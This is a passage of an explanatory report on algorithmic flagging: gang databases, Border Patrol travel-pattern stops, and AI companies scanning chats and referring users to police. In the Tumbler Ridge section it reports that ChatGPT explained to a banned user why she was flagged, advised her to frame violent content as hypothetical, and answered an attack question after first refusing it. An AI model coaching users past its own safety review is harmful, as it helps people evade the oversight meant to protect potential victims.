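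Community detection divides a network into groups that have more links inside them than chance would produce. Here it would put Ana, Ben and Cara in one group and Dev and Eli in another. Four of the five links then fall inside a group, compared with an average of 2.9 if the links were placed at random and each person kept the same number of links. The method picks out a group of cousins, a football team or a congregation as readily as a gang, so the label "gang" has to come from an officer or some other record.

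### How quickly a search widens

If everybody has 100 contacts, a search one step out from a suspect reaches 100 people, two steps reach up to 10,000, and three reach up to 1,000,000. The real numbers are lower because people share contacts. If only half of each person's contacts are new to the search after the first step, three steps still reach 250,000 people.

The US National Security Agency used to search Americans' phone records in this way. Its analysts could go up to three steps from a phone number they suspected was linked to terrorism, until President Obama cut the limit to two in January 2014. If each person has 100 contacts, removing the third step lowers the maximum reach by 99%. Limiting the number of steps can therefore protect more people than limiting whom a search may start from.

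### Shootings in Chicago's co-arrest network

The best-known evidence that a network can reveal danger comes from *Modeling Contagion Through Social Networks to Explain and Predict Gunshot Violence*, which Green, Horel and Papachristos published in a medical journal in 2017. They linked people whom police had arrested together, using almost 1.2 million Chicago arrest records from 2006 to 2014 that covered 462,516 people. The largest connected part of this network contained 138,163 people, of whom 9,773 (7%) were shot during the period.

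The researchers then fitted a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. It belongs to the same family as the earthquake model that PredPol adapted for its maps, but here the aftershocks travel between people instead of places. In outline:

a person's risk today = background risk for the season + the sum, over earlier victims, of (closeness in the network × an effect that fades with time)

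For each shooting, the researchers inferred whether the background risk or an earlier victim was the likelier source. They attributed 7,016 shootings, or 63%, to contagion from an earlier victim. The later victim was typically shot 83 days after the earlier one. The average chain of linked victims had 2.7 people, and the longest had 469. The data connects victims to one another and does not identify who fired, although Newsweek (2017) explained the result as a connection between shooter and victim.

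The 63% is an estimate that depends on the model. Two friends may get shot three months apart because the first shooting led to the second, or because both were already in the same feud, and arrest records and dates cannot fully separate these explanations. PBS quoted an outside epidemiologist, Charles Branas, who said the study was among the first to prove that gun violence works like a disease, but "prove" overstates the evidence.

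The evidence that shootings cluster in small networks is much stronger. Papachristos reports in slides that a group making up about 6% of Chicago's population accounted for 70% of its shootings. Such clustering is a good reason to send outreach workers and trauma care to a network after one of its members is shot.

The study is far less informative about any one member. When Green and colleagues used their full model to rank everyone's risk each day, the top 1% included 6.5% of the victims, compared with 4.3% for a model that used only demographics. More than nine in ten victims were therefore outside the top 1%. That group had about 1,380 people on any given day, and the published figures imply that their average chance of being shot that day was roughly one in 6,000. Green and colleagues recommended offering likely victims social services, "not additional police surveillance". Green told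 Communications of the ACM that because the study modelled who gets shot, its uses were much more in public health.

### CalGang and the spread of a label

Gang databases keep lasting records on people based on their associations. California's CalGang, which dates from 1997, lets police across the state share information on suspected gang members, including people with no criminal convictions. The California State Auditor's *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016) reported that the database held more than 150,000 people, about 65% of them Hispanic and 21% Black.

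To enter someone as a gang member, police generally had to record two of ten criteria, although an admission during a jail interview was enough by itself. The table shows six of the criteria, how often police used each for a first entry, and what the auditors found when they looked for the paperwork.

| Criterion | Share of first entries | Lacked support in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted being a gang member | 58% | 31 of 136 |
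| Seen with documented gang members | 44% | 28 of 98 |
| Gang tattoos | 43% | 16 of 104 |
| Seen in gang areas | 30% | 6 of 63 |
| Gang dress | 25% | 7 of 33 |
| Arrested for an offence typical of gangs | 11% | 29 of 70 |

A teenager who chats with his brother on their own street could meet the second and fourth criteria without doing anything wrong. Once police had entered him as a member, his friends could meet the second criterion by being seen with him, so the label could spread without any new offence. CalGang also had an "affiliate" category for people who associated with gang members and whom an officer suspected of some involvement in crime. Police were supposed to delete an entry after five years, but each newly recorded criterion restarted that period.

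The auditors reviewed 100 people whom four agencies had in the system and found inadequate support for including 13 of them. Police had recorded some people as "seen associating" with gang members when the underlying report did not mention anyone else being there. One man in Sonoma County had told jail staff that he was not currently in the gang and asked them not to house him with its members. The only criterion with any support for including him was association, based on an officer seeing him in the garage of a house that a documented gang member had left. The database also contained 42 people who were supposedly less than a year old when police entered them, 28 of them for admitting to gang membership.

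The error rate of 13 in 100 applies only to the four agencies sampled, not to the whole state. It may understate the problem in those four, because the auditors checked only whether an officer had written down that a tattoo or a jacket was gang-related, not whether the officer was right. Some of the reasoning they encountered was circular. When they questioned an entry based on an arrest for possessing ammunition, an official replied that "possession of ammunition by a gang member is a gang crime", which assumes the gang membership that the arrest was meant to show.

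Police officials told the auditors that being listed in CalGang had little impact, because the database only points officers to reports held elsewhere, and any arrest or warrant must rest on those reports. But the auditors found at least four appeal cases in which CalGang had supported an expert's opinion about gang membership, and three agencies that used it to screen people for jobs or military service.

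California law also adds years to prison sentences for crimes that benefit a gang. California Policy Lab's *Trends in California's Application of Gang Enhancements* (2026) shows that prison admissions with these added years have fallen by 89% since 2013, to fewer than 200 in 2025. Hispanic people made up 71% of those admissions and 44% of prison admissions overall. Prosecutors have to prove the gang connection before a judge can add the years, whereas adding someone to a gang database requires no such proof.

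CalGang is still running, and state law now requires yearly figures on who is in it, which appear in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Annual Report on CalGang for 2025*. Opposition to the system crosses political lines. The ACLU of Southern California saw the audit as confirming its long-held view that CalGang violates privacy. *Guilt by Association* (Hofer and Fuentes, 2025), written for the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, also attacks the system.

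### London's Gangs Violence Matrix

London's police used a smaller list, the Gangs Violence Matrix, from 2012 to 2024. According to the Metropolitan Police's web page about the list, a person had to be identified as a gang member to be added, and reliable intelligence from more than one source had to corroborate this. The police defined a gang as a fairly durable, mostly street-based group of young people who saw themselves as a group and engaged in crime and violence. The rule did not require the person to have committed an offence. Officers then scored each person on violence, weapons and intelligence reports, and graded them red, amber or green. As in Chicago, the same grade could reflect the harm a person might do or the danger they were in.

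Black people made up 78% of those on the Metropolitan Police's gangs database, the Gangs Matrix, according to ITPro's *ICO says Metropolitan Police breached data protection laws with Gangs Matrix*, but only about 13% of London's residents. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data regulator, began investigating in 2017 after Amnesty International raised concerns. ICO's *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix* summarises its 2018 findings that the database had a valid purpose but the police were using it unlawfully, because they did not properly separate victims from offenders and shared the data more widely than necessary. BBC News' *Met Police's gangs database shared victims' data* reported the ICO's warning that this sharing could have affected people's access to education, training, social services and housing.

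In 2020 the Mayor of London announced that the list had shrunk by 31% in a year, to 2,676 people. The police removed nearly 490 people in the lowest band. Some of them had a harm score of zero, meaning the police's own scoring had found no measurable harm, and had stayed on the list because of the gang label.

The force argued that the Matrix saved lives, citing a 2018 review by the Mayor's office that analysed 7,000 people who had been on the list. Their convictions, cautions and warnings rose before they were added, dropped sharply once they were on it, and kept falling after they left. But without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the fall the Matrix caused. Police add people when their offending is at its worst, and offending at a peak tends to fall anyway. Young men also commit fewer crimes as they get older, and those who go to prison have little chance to offend on the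 street.

Research by the Mayor's office in October 2022 found more young Black men on the Matrix than either recorded offending or recorded victimisation would predict, and could not rule out ethnicity as a reason. The Metropolitan Police settled a legal challenge that year. On 13 February 2024, it replaced the Matrix with the Violence Harm Assessment, which scores people mainly on reported violent crimes. The force says it now scores each person separately and does not add anyone to the list for being a listed person's friend or relative. Scores from crime reports fall by a third each year.

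This change addresses much of the objection to flagging people by association. However, Ffrench and Whitfield, who have criticised both tools, point out that 67% of the people on the new list were Black in May 2024. Most of the racial gap therefore remained after the gang label was removed. Part of it may reflect who commits the violence that people report, and part may reflect whom the police identify as suspects. The percentage alone does not show how much each contributes.

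### Guilt by association

Critics object that a link shows whom a person knows, and people do not choose their relatives, neighbours or classmates. Someone who grows up where gangs are active will know gang members. Open Rights Group argues that gang matrices undermine the presumption of innocence. It also says that prosecutors use online content to build "gang narratives" in joint enterprise cases. In these cases, English courts can convict someone of a crime for intentionally helping or encouraging another person to commit it, and a photograph with friends who were involved can help make a bystander look like a participant.

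U.S. courts have accepted part of the objection. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), the Supreme Court held that police do not have probable cause to search someone merely because that person is near a suspect. Police in that case had a warrant to search a bar and its bartender for drugs, but they also searched the customers.

Police reply that they can't investigate organised crime without mapping associates. A conspiracy is an agreement between people, and the head of a drug ring may never touch the drugs, so calls and payments may be the only evidence of his role. Research on offenders gives this argument some support. *Victims, offenders and victim-offender overlaps of knife crime* cites one study in which young people committed more offences when their delinquent friends were more central to their social network, and another in which members of close-knit groups tended to specialise in the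 same crimes.

The reply is right about investigations, but it does not justify lists like these. A detective who sees that a suspect paid someone £5,000 can check why and drop the lead if the money was for a car, whereas police can keep an association in a gang database without having to find out what it meant. The Metropolitan Police also said that the Matrix was not a tool for tackling serious and organised crime, so the strongest argument for mapping associates has little bearing on it.

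### Starting from a suspect or searching everybody

Whether a flag is treated as a lead to check or as a label that marks someone as a suspect also depends on where the search begins. Investigators may trace contacts outward from someone they already have grounds to suspect, or they may search a whole population for suspicious patterns, such as a phone that takes short calls from many people who never call each other. A street dealer's phone can show this pattern, but so can a plumber's or a midwife's.

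Suppose one phone in 10,000 belongs to a dealer, and a program recognises 90% of dealers' phones while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 of the rest. In a search of a million phones, it would flag 90 dealers and about 1,000 other people, so only 8% of its flags would be right. If detectives instead ran the program on the 100 contacts of a known dealer, five of whom also deal, it would find four or five of them on average and wrongly flag somebody in only about one such search in ten. In practice the gap in accuracy would be smaller, because a dealer's innocent friends probably resemble dealers more than strangers do.

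The program performs better in the second search because the base rate is 500 times higher. That advantage shrinks with each step away from the suspect, as the people reached become more like the general population. By the third step, investigators who started with one well-founded suspicion may be searching most of a city. They can keep the advantage by requiring separate grounds for suspecting a contact before they look at that person's contacts.

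## Flagging unusual travel and spending

Unlike a search that works outward from a known dealer, anomaly detection begins without anyone the police have grounds to suspect, and often without records of past offenders to learn from. The software builds a model of normal behaviour from everybody's data and flags whatever departs from it. Banks use it to catch stolen cards. If someone uses a card in Manila to buy three televisions, and that card is normally used for groceries in Ohio, the bank texts the customer and soon knows whether the flag was right. The US Border Patrol looks for unusual behaviour among drivers, and its flags can lead to a roadside search.

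### An invented trip to Laredo

Suppose Nora, who lives in Austin, Texas, drives 235 miles to Laredo, on the Mexican border. She stays four hours and comes home partly by back roads. Software compares the plate-reader records of this trip with those of her car's earlier trips.

| What the software works out | Why it looks suspicious | Innocent trips that look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Origin: the car rarely leaves Austin | The trip breaks a routine | A holiday, a funeral, a new job |
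| Border proximity: it reached Laredo | Smugglers collect loads near the border | Shopping, a visit to grandparents |
| Turnaround: it left after four hours | That is short for a visit but long enough to load a car | A business meeting, a court date |
| Route: it missed a camera on the main highway | The driver may have avoided a checkpoint | Roadworks, a detour for lunch, a misread plate |

None of these facts is unusual by itself, so the software looks for the combination. Suppose one long trip in 20 goes to the border, one in 10 of those turns back within a few hours, and one in 25 of those leaves the main highway. Nora's pattern then occurs once in 5,000 long trips. If the cameras record a million long trips a day, the software will flag about 200 of them. It would flag nearly as many on a day when nobody smuggled anything, because the number depends almost entirely on how unusual the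 pattern is.

Suppose that one trip in 10,000 carries contraband, and that one in 50 of those follows Nora's pattern. The million trips then include 100 by smugglers. The software flags two of them and misses the other 98, whose driving looked normal. It also flags about 200 other drivers, so its precision is about 1%. A flagged driver like Nora is a hundred times more likely to be a smuggler than the average driver, but she is still almost certainly innocent.

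Data on ordinary traffic can show how rare a pattern is, but not how many smugglers follow it, which determines whether the flag is informative. An agency could estimate that number from its past seizures, but seizures, like the drug crimes that patrols discover, reflect where officers chose to look.

### Cameras in traffic barrels

The Associated Press (AP) published the first detailed account of the Border Patrol's program for monitoring drivers, *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025). The article draws on interviews with eight former officials who knew the program directly and on thousands of pages of documents. The program began about a decade ago to combat smuggling near the border and has expanded over the past five years.

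In 2017, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, got permission to run license plate readers inside the country. Its policy then was to remove hidden cameras once an investigation ended. In October 2025, an AP photographer visited sites named in more than two dozen Arizona permit applications and found most of the hidden equipment still there. Agents often hide the cameras in orange and yellow roadwork barrels. One camera near Phoenix was more than 120 miles from Mexico, and others monitored traffic around Detroit and on the way to Chicago.

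The agency can also use a national camera network run by the Drug Enforcement Administration, and for a time it could search at least 1,600 Flock license plate readers in 22 states. A federal grant program called Operation Stonegarden pays local police for plate readers and for overtime spent on Border Patrol priorities. The program gave out $342 million over four years, and in 2025 Congress set aside another $450 million for the next four.

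In a budget request, CBP described software called the Conveyance Monitoring and Predictive Recognition System, which checks plates against lists of wanted vehicles and helps in "identifying travel patterns indicative of illegal border related activities". A former official told Tau and Burke that the agency had learned to build "patterns of life" from vehicles' movements and pick out "abnormal" routes, including ones that seemed to avoid checkpoints. Agents have also treated back roads, rental cars and short trips to the border region as suspicious. Those sound more like rules written by experienced agents than anomalies found by a program, so the system may combine the two. Tau and Burke could not determine how the algorithm defines a quick turnaround or an odd route.

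A person inspects each flag and may pass it to local police, who look for a traffic violation that justifies a stop. Officers call these "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stops because they hide the real reason for the stop. Joel Babb, a sheriff's deputy in Bexar County, Texas, testified that under the state's traffic code "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for". Babb received tips in a WhatsApp group called Northwest Highway, where federal agents and Texas officers discussed vehicles' movements. Messages from the summer of 2025 show that group members stopped US citizens and then shared the citizens' home addresses and social media profiles.

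Such a flag usually concerns a crime that may already be under way, such as carrying drugs in the boot, so it fits the strict definition of pre-crime only loosely. But when police stop the car, they have not established any crime, and they know mainly that the driver's trip was unusual.

### Drivers whose trips looked wrong

The best-documented stop involved Alek Schott, a Houston man who sells oilfield supplies. In 2022 he drove to Carrizo Springs, Texas, spent the night at a hotel about 80 miles from the border, went to a business meeting with a colleague and headed home. Babb stopped him at the Border Patrol's request and said he had drifted over a lane line. According to Reason's *Mass surveillance is powering a new era of pretextual traffic stops* (2025), officers said a dog had detected drugs, and they held Schott for over an hour while they searched his truck and found nothing.

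Schott sued in 2023 with the help of the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm. Dashcam footage showed that he had not drifted. On 28 September 2026 a federal jury found the county liable (Institute for Justice, *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program*, 2026). Putman (2026) reported in *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* that the verdict centred on the fact that the supposed violation never happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. The verdict therefore does little to settle whether the Border Patrol may flag drivers for where they go.

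It is also uncertain whether an algorithm singled Schott out. Federal agents knew that he had met a woman at the hotel before they drove to the meeting together, which the agents could hardly have learned from a plate reader. Somebody may have been watching him in person or through other cameras.

In February 2025, Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo was driving south through Kingsville, Texas, with packages that immigrant families in South Carolina were sending to Mexico. The Border Patrol told local police that his truck and trailer could contain contraband, and an officer stopped him for driving 50 mph in a 45 mph zone. He agreed to a search. Officers found no contraband but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he had thousands of dollars in cash. His employer said the money came from customers, who normally pay in cash. Prosecutors never brought charges and eventually dropped their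 attempt to keep the cash and vehicles. His employer estimates spending $20,000 on legal fees.

Other accounts rest on a driver's word. Stanley (2026), in *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns*, interviewed Grace Knowles, a woman in her twenties whom an officer stopped on a road trip in September 2025, supposedly for staying too long in the left lane. She said he told her he was with the FBI and that her plate showed suspicious travel patterns. He doubted she had come from New Orleans because his system had no readings of her car there, but she convinced him with a pamphlet from a whiskey museum. He then showed her a map of where cameras had photographed her car, and talked about drug and human trafficking and people he had caught with large sums of money.

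Stanley thinks the Border Patrol may have been behind this stop, but that is uncertain because the officer claimed to be from the FBI. Her story also points to a weakness that better algorithms would not fix. Because cameras do not cover every road, a missing reading can make an honest driver seem to be lying.

Some drivers only have to answer questions. Stanley cites The Markup's *He saw an abandoned trailer. Then, he uncovered a surveillance network* (2026), in which border officers asked a California grandmother why she spent so much time at local casinos. She said they told her it just seemed suspicious.

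### Teams that look at money

In September 2026, *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026) named for the first time the units behind some of these tips, the Border Patrol's Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. Cox identified one team in the Spokane sector, on the Canadian border, and another in Laredo. CBP has 20 sectors and would not say whether others have teams.

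Cox learned about them from Kyle Olson, whom the Montana Highway Patrol stopped one night in May 2026 as he drove home to Wisconsin. Sergeant James Beck told Olson that the stop was for a partly obstructed number plate. During his prosecution, Olson received a government document by Matthew Phelps, an analyst on the Spokane team. Phelps wrote that he had seen information suggesting "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity" and had passed it to the Highway Patrol.

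The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data* quotes Beck's report, which mentions only "indicators of possible narcotics trafficking". A reader could not tell from the report that the indicators were financial, or that they described a pattern rather than a known drug deal.

Olson's car contained cannabis edibles, cuttings and hash oil. He says he got them at the licensed farm in California where he works. The officers had his blood tested and charged him with driving under the influence, and prosecutors later added possession with intent to distribute. The New Republic suggests that reporters found no case in which the program led to someone who had committed a crime. That seems too strong, since the police found drugs in the car of a man the analyst had linked to drugs, and CBP would presumably count the stop as a success.

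Olson's case is weak evidence for the financial method, though. According to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*, Phelps had also looked at Olson's earlier arrests and criminal history, which may have mattered more than his spending. A legal job can also produce payments that look like drug money. Many banks avoid the cannabis industry because federal law still prohibits most of it, so its workers may handle a lot of cash. Waiters, market traders and people who send money to relatives abroad may do so too.

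CBP declined to say which financial activity it monitors or whether it gets warrants for the records. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, writes in *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* that the agency also will not disclose how it acquired the records. One plausible source is the suspicious activity reports that banks file with the Treasury, but no published evidence confirms this.

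### Travel flags that any police force can buy

Companies now sell similar analysis to local police. In July 2025, Stanley first noticed Flock advertising software that it said could alert officers to vehicles with suspicious travel patterns and identify vehicles that often appear together. He sees this as a move from investigating suspicious vehicles to "generating suspicion" where there was none. According to the ACLU of Maine, Flock's competitors Vigilant and Rekor also advertise software that flags suspicious travel.

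Stanley describes documents obtained by Wired showing that a newer Flock system lets officers ask an AI open-ended questions. The AI searches plate readings together with arrest records, case files and data brokers' records. Some police forces already use the system. An officer could in principle ask for every car that drove to the border and back within a day, which would let a small town's police do what the Border Patrol does.

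Officers can judge a journey suspicious without a dedicated feature. In April 2025 police singled out a man who drove back and forth between Wisconsin and Michigan, noting that Michigan was "a known source State for Marijuana". Cannabis is legal in Michigan but not in Wisconsin, though thousands of people cross that state line for other reasons. The ACLU of Maine reports that officers across the country regularly give "pattern of life" as their reason for searching Flock's network.

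### CBP's defence and Senator Markey's questions

CBP told the AP that its plate readers help to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that "a stringent, multi-layered policy framework" and the Constitution govern their use. It also said that the Border Patrol may legally operate anywhere in the United States. A former official defended the software as a more sophisticated version of what agents have always done, which is to develop hunches about smugglers' routes, find a legal reason to stop a car and question the driver.

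The comparison is partly fair, since an agent's hunch could also be wrong and no one measured how often that happened. But an agent could follow only a few cars, while the cameras cover millions of drivers. The officer who makes the stop may also know almost nothing about the reason for it. When lawyers asked Babb about the federal agents' methods, he said he just knew that they had "a lot of toys". Laperruque calls the result "synthetic suspicion", meaning that software creates the justification for police action and displaces evidence and human review. In Olson's case an analyst reviewed the information, but the officer on the road had only the analyst's summary.

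In a letter of 24 November 2025, Senator Markey's office asked CBP to stop using the system and to explain it. Markey asked whether the agency had tested the algorithm's accuracy before using it and whether it was still testing it. He asked how many times officers had flagged people, how often flags led to stops or arrests, and how many later proved wrong. He also asked about data brokers, how long the agency keeps the data, and whether it had assessed the program under the Fourth Amendment, and set a deadline of 15 December. In September 2026 CBP was still telling reporters that it does not discuss its "specific analytical methods, data sources, targeting criteria" or system capabilities.

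The agency says disclosure would help criminals and endanger officers. This is a good reason to withhold camera locations and the exact rules, because a smuggler who knew that a four-hour stay in Laredo triggers a flag would stay longer. It does not apply to the totals Markey asked for, because nobody could use the number of drivers stopped last year, or the share who were carrying contraband, to choose a route.

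### Why outsiders cannot calculate the error rate

Only two rough figures for the program's success rate are public. A former agent who worked on the program in California told Tau and Burke that it found contraband 85% of the time once he learned which patterns looked suspicious. After searching Schott's truck, Babb said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens", which implies a success rate of about 10%. Babb may have meant all his unit's searches, including those without a federal tip. A second former official, from another sector, knew of no successful interceptions based solely on plate patterns.

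Even if the 85% is accurate, it may reflect the agent's judgment more than the algorithm's accuracy. Suppose the software flagged 1,000 vehicles, he picked the 20 that looked worst, and 17 of those had contraband. His success rate would be 85%, but as few as 1.7% of the software's flags could be right, since nobody searched the other 980 vehicles. Judging the algorithm requires knowing how many vehicles it flagged, how many of those police stopped and searched, and what they found. It also requires knowing how often comparable searches without a flag find contraband, because police on a smuggling route will sometimes find drugs whichever cars they choose.

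The known cases cannot fill this gap because they are not a fair sample. When police release a driver without charge, there is usually no court record, and the driver may never learn about the flag. Prosecution is more likely if police find contraband, and it can bring the tip to light, as it did for Olson. But former officials said that the agency had offered to drop charges when a case threatened to expose its hidden cameras, so some flags that led to contraband are missing too. Schott guesses that for each driver who sues, a thousand cannot afford to or give up.

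Missed smugglers are even harder to count. If CBP records the outcomes of its stops, it could calculate how often they find something. But to learn how many smugglers pass the cameras without being flagged, it would have to search a random sample of unflagged cars, and away from the border the Fourth Amendment generally forbids searching a car without consent or probable cause.

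## How AI companies flag their own users and critics

Chatbot companies often hold written statements of intent, because users tell chatbots whom they hate and sometimes what they want to do about it. A license-plate reader can record that a driver went to Laredo, but not why. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both scan conversations for signs of violence, have employees read some of them, and report a small number of users to the police. Anthropic's security staff also watch for trouble from people who may never have used Claude, including protesters.

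### From a message to a police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes four stages between a message and the police.

1. Detection: automated tools scan what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers, which are programs trained to sort text into categories such as threatening and harmless, and software that recognises copies of known files.
2. Human review: trained employees read the flagged exchange with the surrounding conversation and look at the user's past behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, close the account or pass the case on.
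3. Deeper investigation: if a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, investigators rate the risk using "structured criteria". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
4. Police referral: OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others.

Users can appeal against a ban. OpenAI describes no way to contest a referral, and a user may not know that one exists.

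Some risks only become clear over a long conversation or several shorter ones, so OpenAI also has a model write short summaries of earlier safety concerns. OpenAI says it keeps these summaries for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. The summaries' stated purpose is to make ChatGPT's replies more careful, for example by leaving out details or calming the user down.

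OpenAI treats suicidal users differently. It wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reported OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning.

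Anthropic appears to use a similar process. According to a Florida arrest report, its software monitors for key phrases and possible threats and sends the most serious statements to a human team, which can report them to the police.

### One right flag in a thousand

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, and at that scale even an extremely accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms. If 1,000 of a service's billion users were planning violence, a classifier that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag 990 planners and about a million other people. Only about one flag in a thousand would be correct.

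The employees who read the flagged conversations must reject nearly all of them. The table shows whom the company would report if these employees recognised 99% of the planners and wrongly passed on either 1% or 0.1% of the others.

| | Planners | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 990 | About 1,000,000 |
| Reported, if reviewers wrongly pass on 1% | 980 | 10,000 |
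| Reported, if reviewers wrongly pass on 0.1% | 980 | 1,000 |

If reviewers wrongly reported one in every hundred innocent users, they would report ten innocent people for every planner. To get even half of their referrals right, they would have to clear 999 of every 1,000 innocent users whose cases reached them. They would have to judge strangers from text alone, when an angry teenager may write much the same thing as someone with a plan.

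OpenAI's published accounts contain no error rates, so its real performance could be better or worse than this. The 99% would be especially hard to check, because nobody has a list of the users who were planning violence.

Reviewers can protect innocent users by requiring strong evidence, such as a named target and a date, but they will then miss people who plan violence without mentioning those details. OpenAI had a similarly strict rule in 2025, and in June of that year it decided not to report a user who later killed eight people.

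### The account OpenAI closed before Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's automated system flagged a British Columbia teenager's account because the teenager had been describing scenarios involving gun violence. Mother Jones (2026) reports that a group of employees debated whether to tell the police. Company leaders decided the case did not meet the threshold of "credible and imminent" risk, and OpenAI banned the account without telling the authorities.

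On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home in the small town of Tumbler Ridge. She then shot dead five students and an educator at the secondary school before killing herself. Another 27 people were wounded (Government of British Columbia, 2026).

The two sides describe the June decision differently. A lawsuit on behalf of a badly injured 12-year-old alleges that a safety team urged management to notify the authorities and that management refused, according to Michigan Public (2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that "based on what we could see at that time", the company had not found credible and imminent planning. Both accounts could be true if the employees who raised the alarm used their own judgment and management applied the written rule.

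After the ban, the teenager opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after her name became public. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, interviewed Mark Follman, the Mother Jones journalist who read large parts of both accounts. Follman reported that she told ChatGPT about the ban, and that it explained what had triggered the flag and advised her to present violent content as fictional or hypothetical. ChatGPT refused one request about an attack, then answered it when she added the word "hypothetically". On the day of the killings, she asked about the timing of past school shootings.

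OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions, including whether its systems ever flagged the second account. If they did, human review failed again. If they did not, the classifiers missed months of violent conversation from someone the company had already banned, and a looser rule for reviewers would not have helped because the case would never have reached them.

Nobody can know whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said that OpenAI had a chance to potentially prevent it. Officers might have removed weapons from the home, or they might have left after speaking to a teenager who had not committed an obvious crime. The killings came eight months later, a long time for the effect of any single visit to last.

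### A looser rule with nearly the same wording

In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary announced that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. Reviewers could now find an imminent risk even if a user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new rules, she wrote, the company would have reported the account it banned in June. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds for automated flags.

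O'Leary dated the start of this work to "several months ago", so OpenAI may have been loosening its rules before the attack. She did not mention any attempt to apply the looser rules to accounts it had already closed. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, soon asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to send it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

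Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the town in April that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW. OpenAI published its account of the four stages a few days later, and Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticizes the account for never mentioning Tumbler Ridge.

The published threshold for a report hardly changed, from "credible and imminent" before the attack to "imminent and credible" afterwards. The same account did not meet it in 2025 but would now, so users cannot tell from the policy what would lead to a report. The more flexible interpretation should catch more people like the Tumbler Ridge shooter. It will also catch more people who write about violence without a target, a weapon or a date, most of whom are not planning an attack.

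OpenAI announced further changes on 30 October. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. ChatGPT will also give users less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking. Ending a chat or pausing an account is much milder than calling the police, so a mistake does less harm. But the limits on information also affect historians and worried parents who have done nothing suspicious.

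### Two hundred referrals without a baseline

In the same announcement OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, and said that they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, lists what the company left out:

- the countries and agencies that received the referrals
- how many concerned a threat to a specific person
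- how many led to an arrest or a charge
- the figure for any earlier quarter
- the number of users or conversations it had screened

Without the outcomes, nobody outside OpenAI can estimate how many of the 200 people were dangerous. The total does show that OpenAI refers very few of its users, since 200 referrals among 800 million users would be one for every four million.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page shows that the company received 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests. OpenAI reported users on its own initiative more often in three months than governments had asked for users' conversations in the previous six. In the first half of 2026 it also sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation. US law requires companies to report apparent child abuse imagery when they find it,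 but OpenAI decides for itself when to report a threat of violence.

To support its claim about disrupted plots, OpenAI linked to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a man in Brazil. Brazilian police held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August, so they must have detained him around 20 June. OpenAI therefore seems to have reported him before the quarter its figure covers.

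OpenAI promises a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has committed to including "relevant data" and anonymised examples, but not any particular measure. The most useful measure would be the share of referrals in which the police found real evidence of a plan. OpenAI may not be able to calculate this without the police telling it the outcome of each referral.

### Three users whom companies reported

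The Brazilian case is the clearest example of a referral that may have protected somebody. According to the news report that Rijo summarises, a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo state spent two months discussing with ChatGPT how to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. After his release, the farmer had to wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from the boy. The man denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

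This objection has some force. A chatbot can suggest ideas, encourage them or set up a piece of fiction, so a user's messages may look much worse without its replies. The replies could equally show that the user pressed on after several refusals, so a court needs both halves of the conversation to know which happened.

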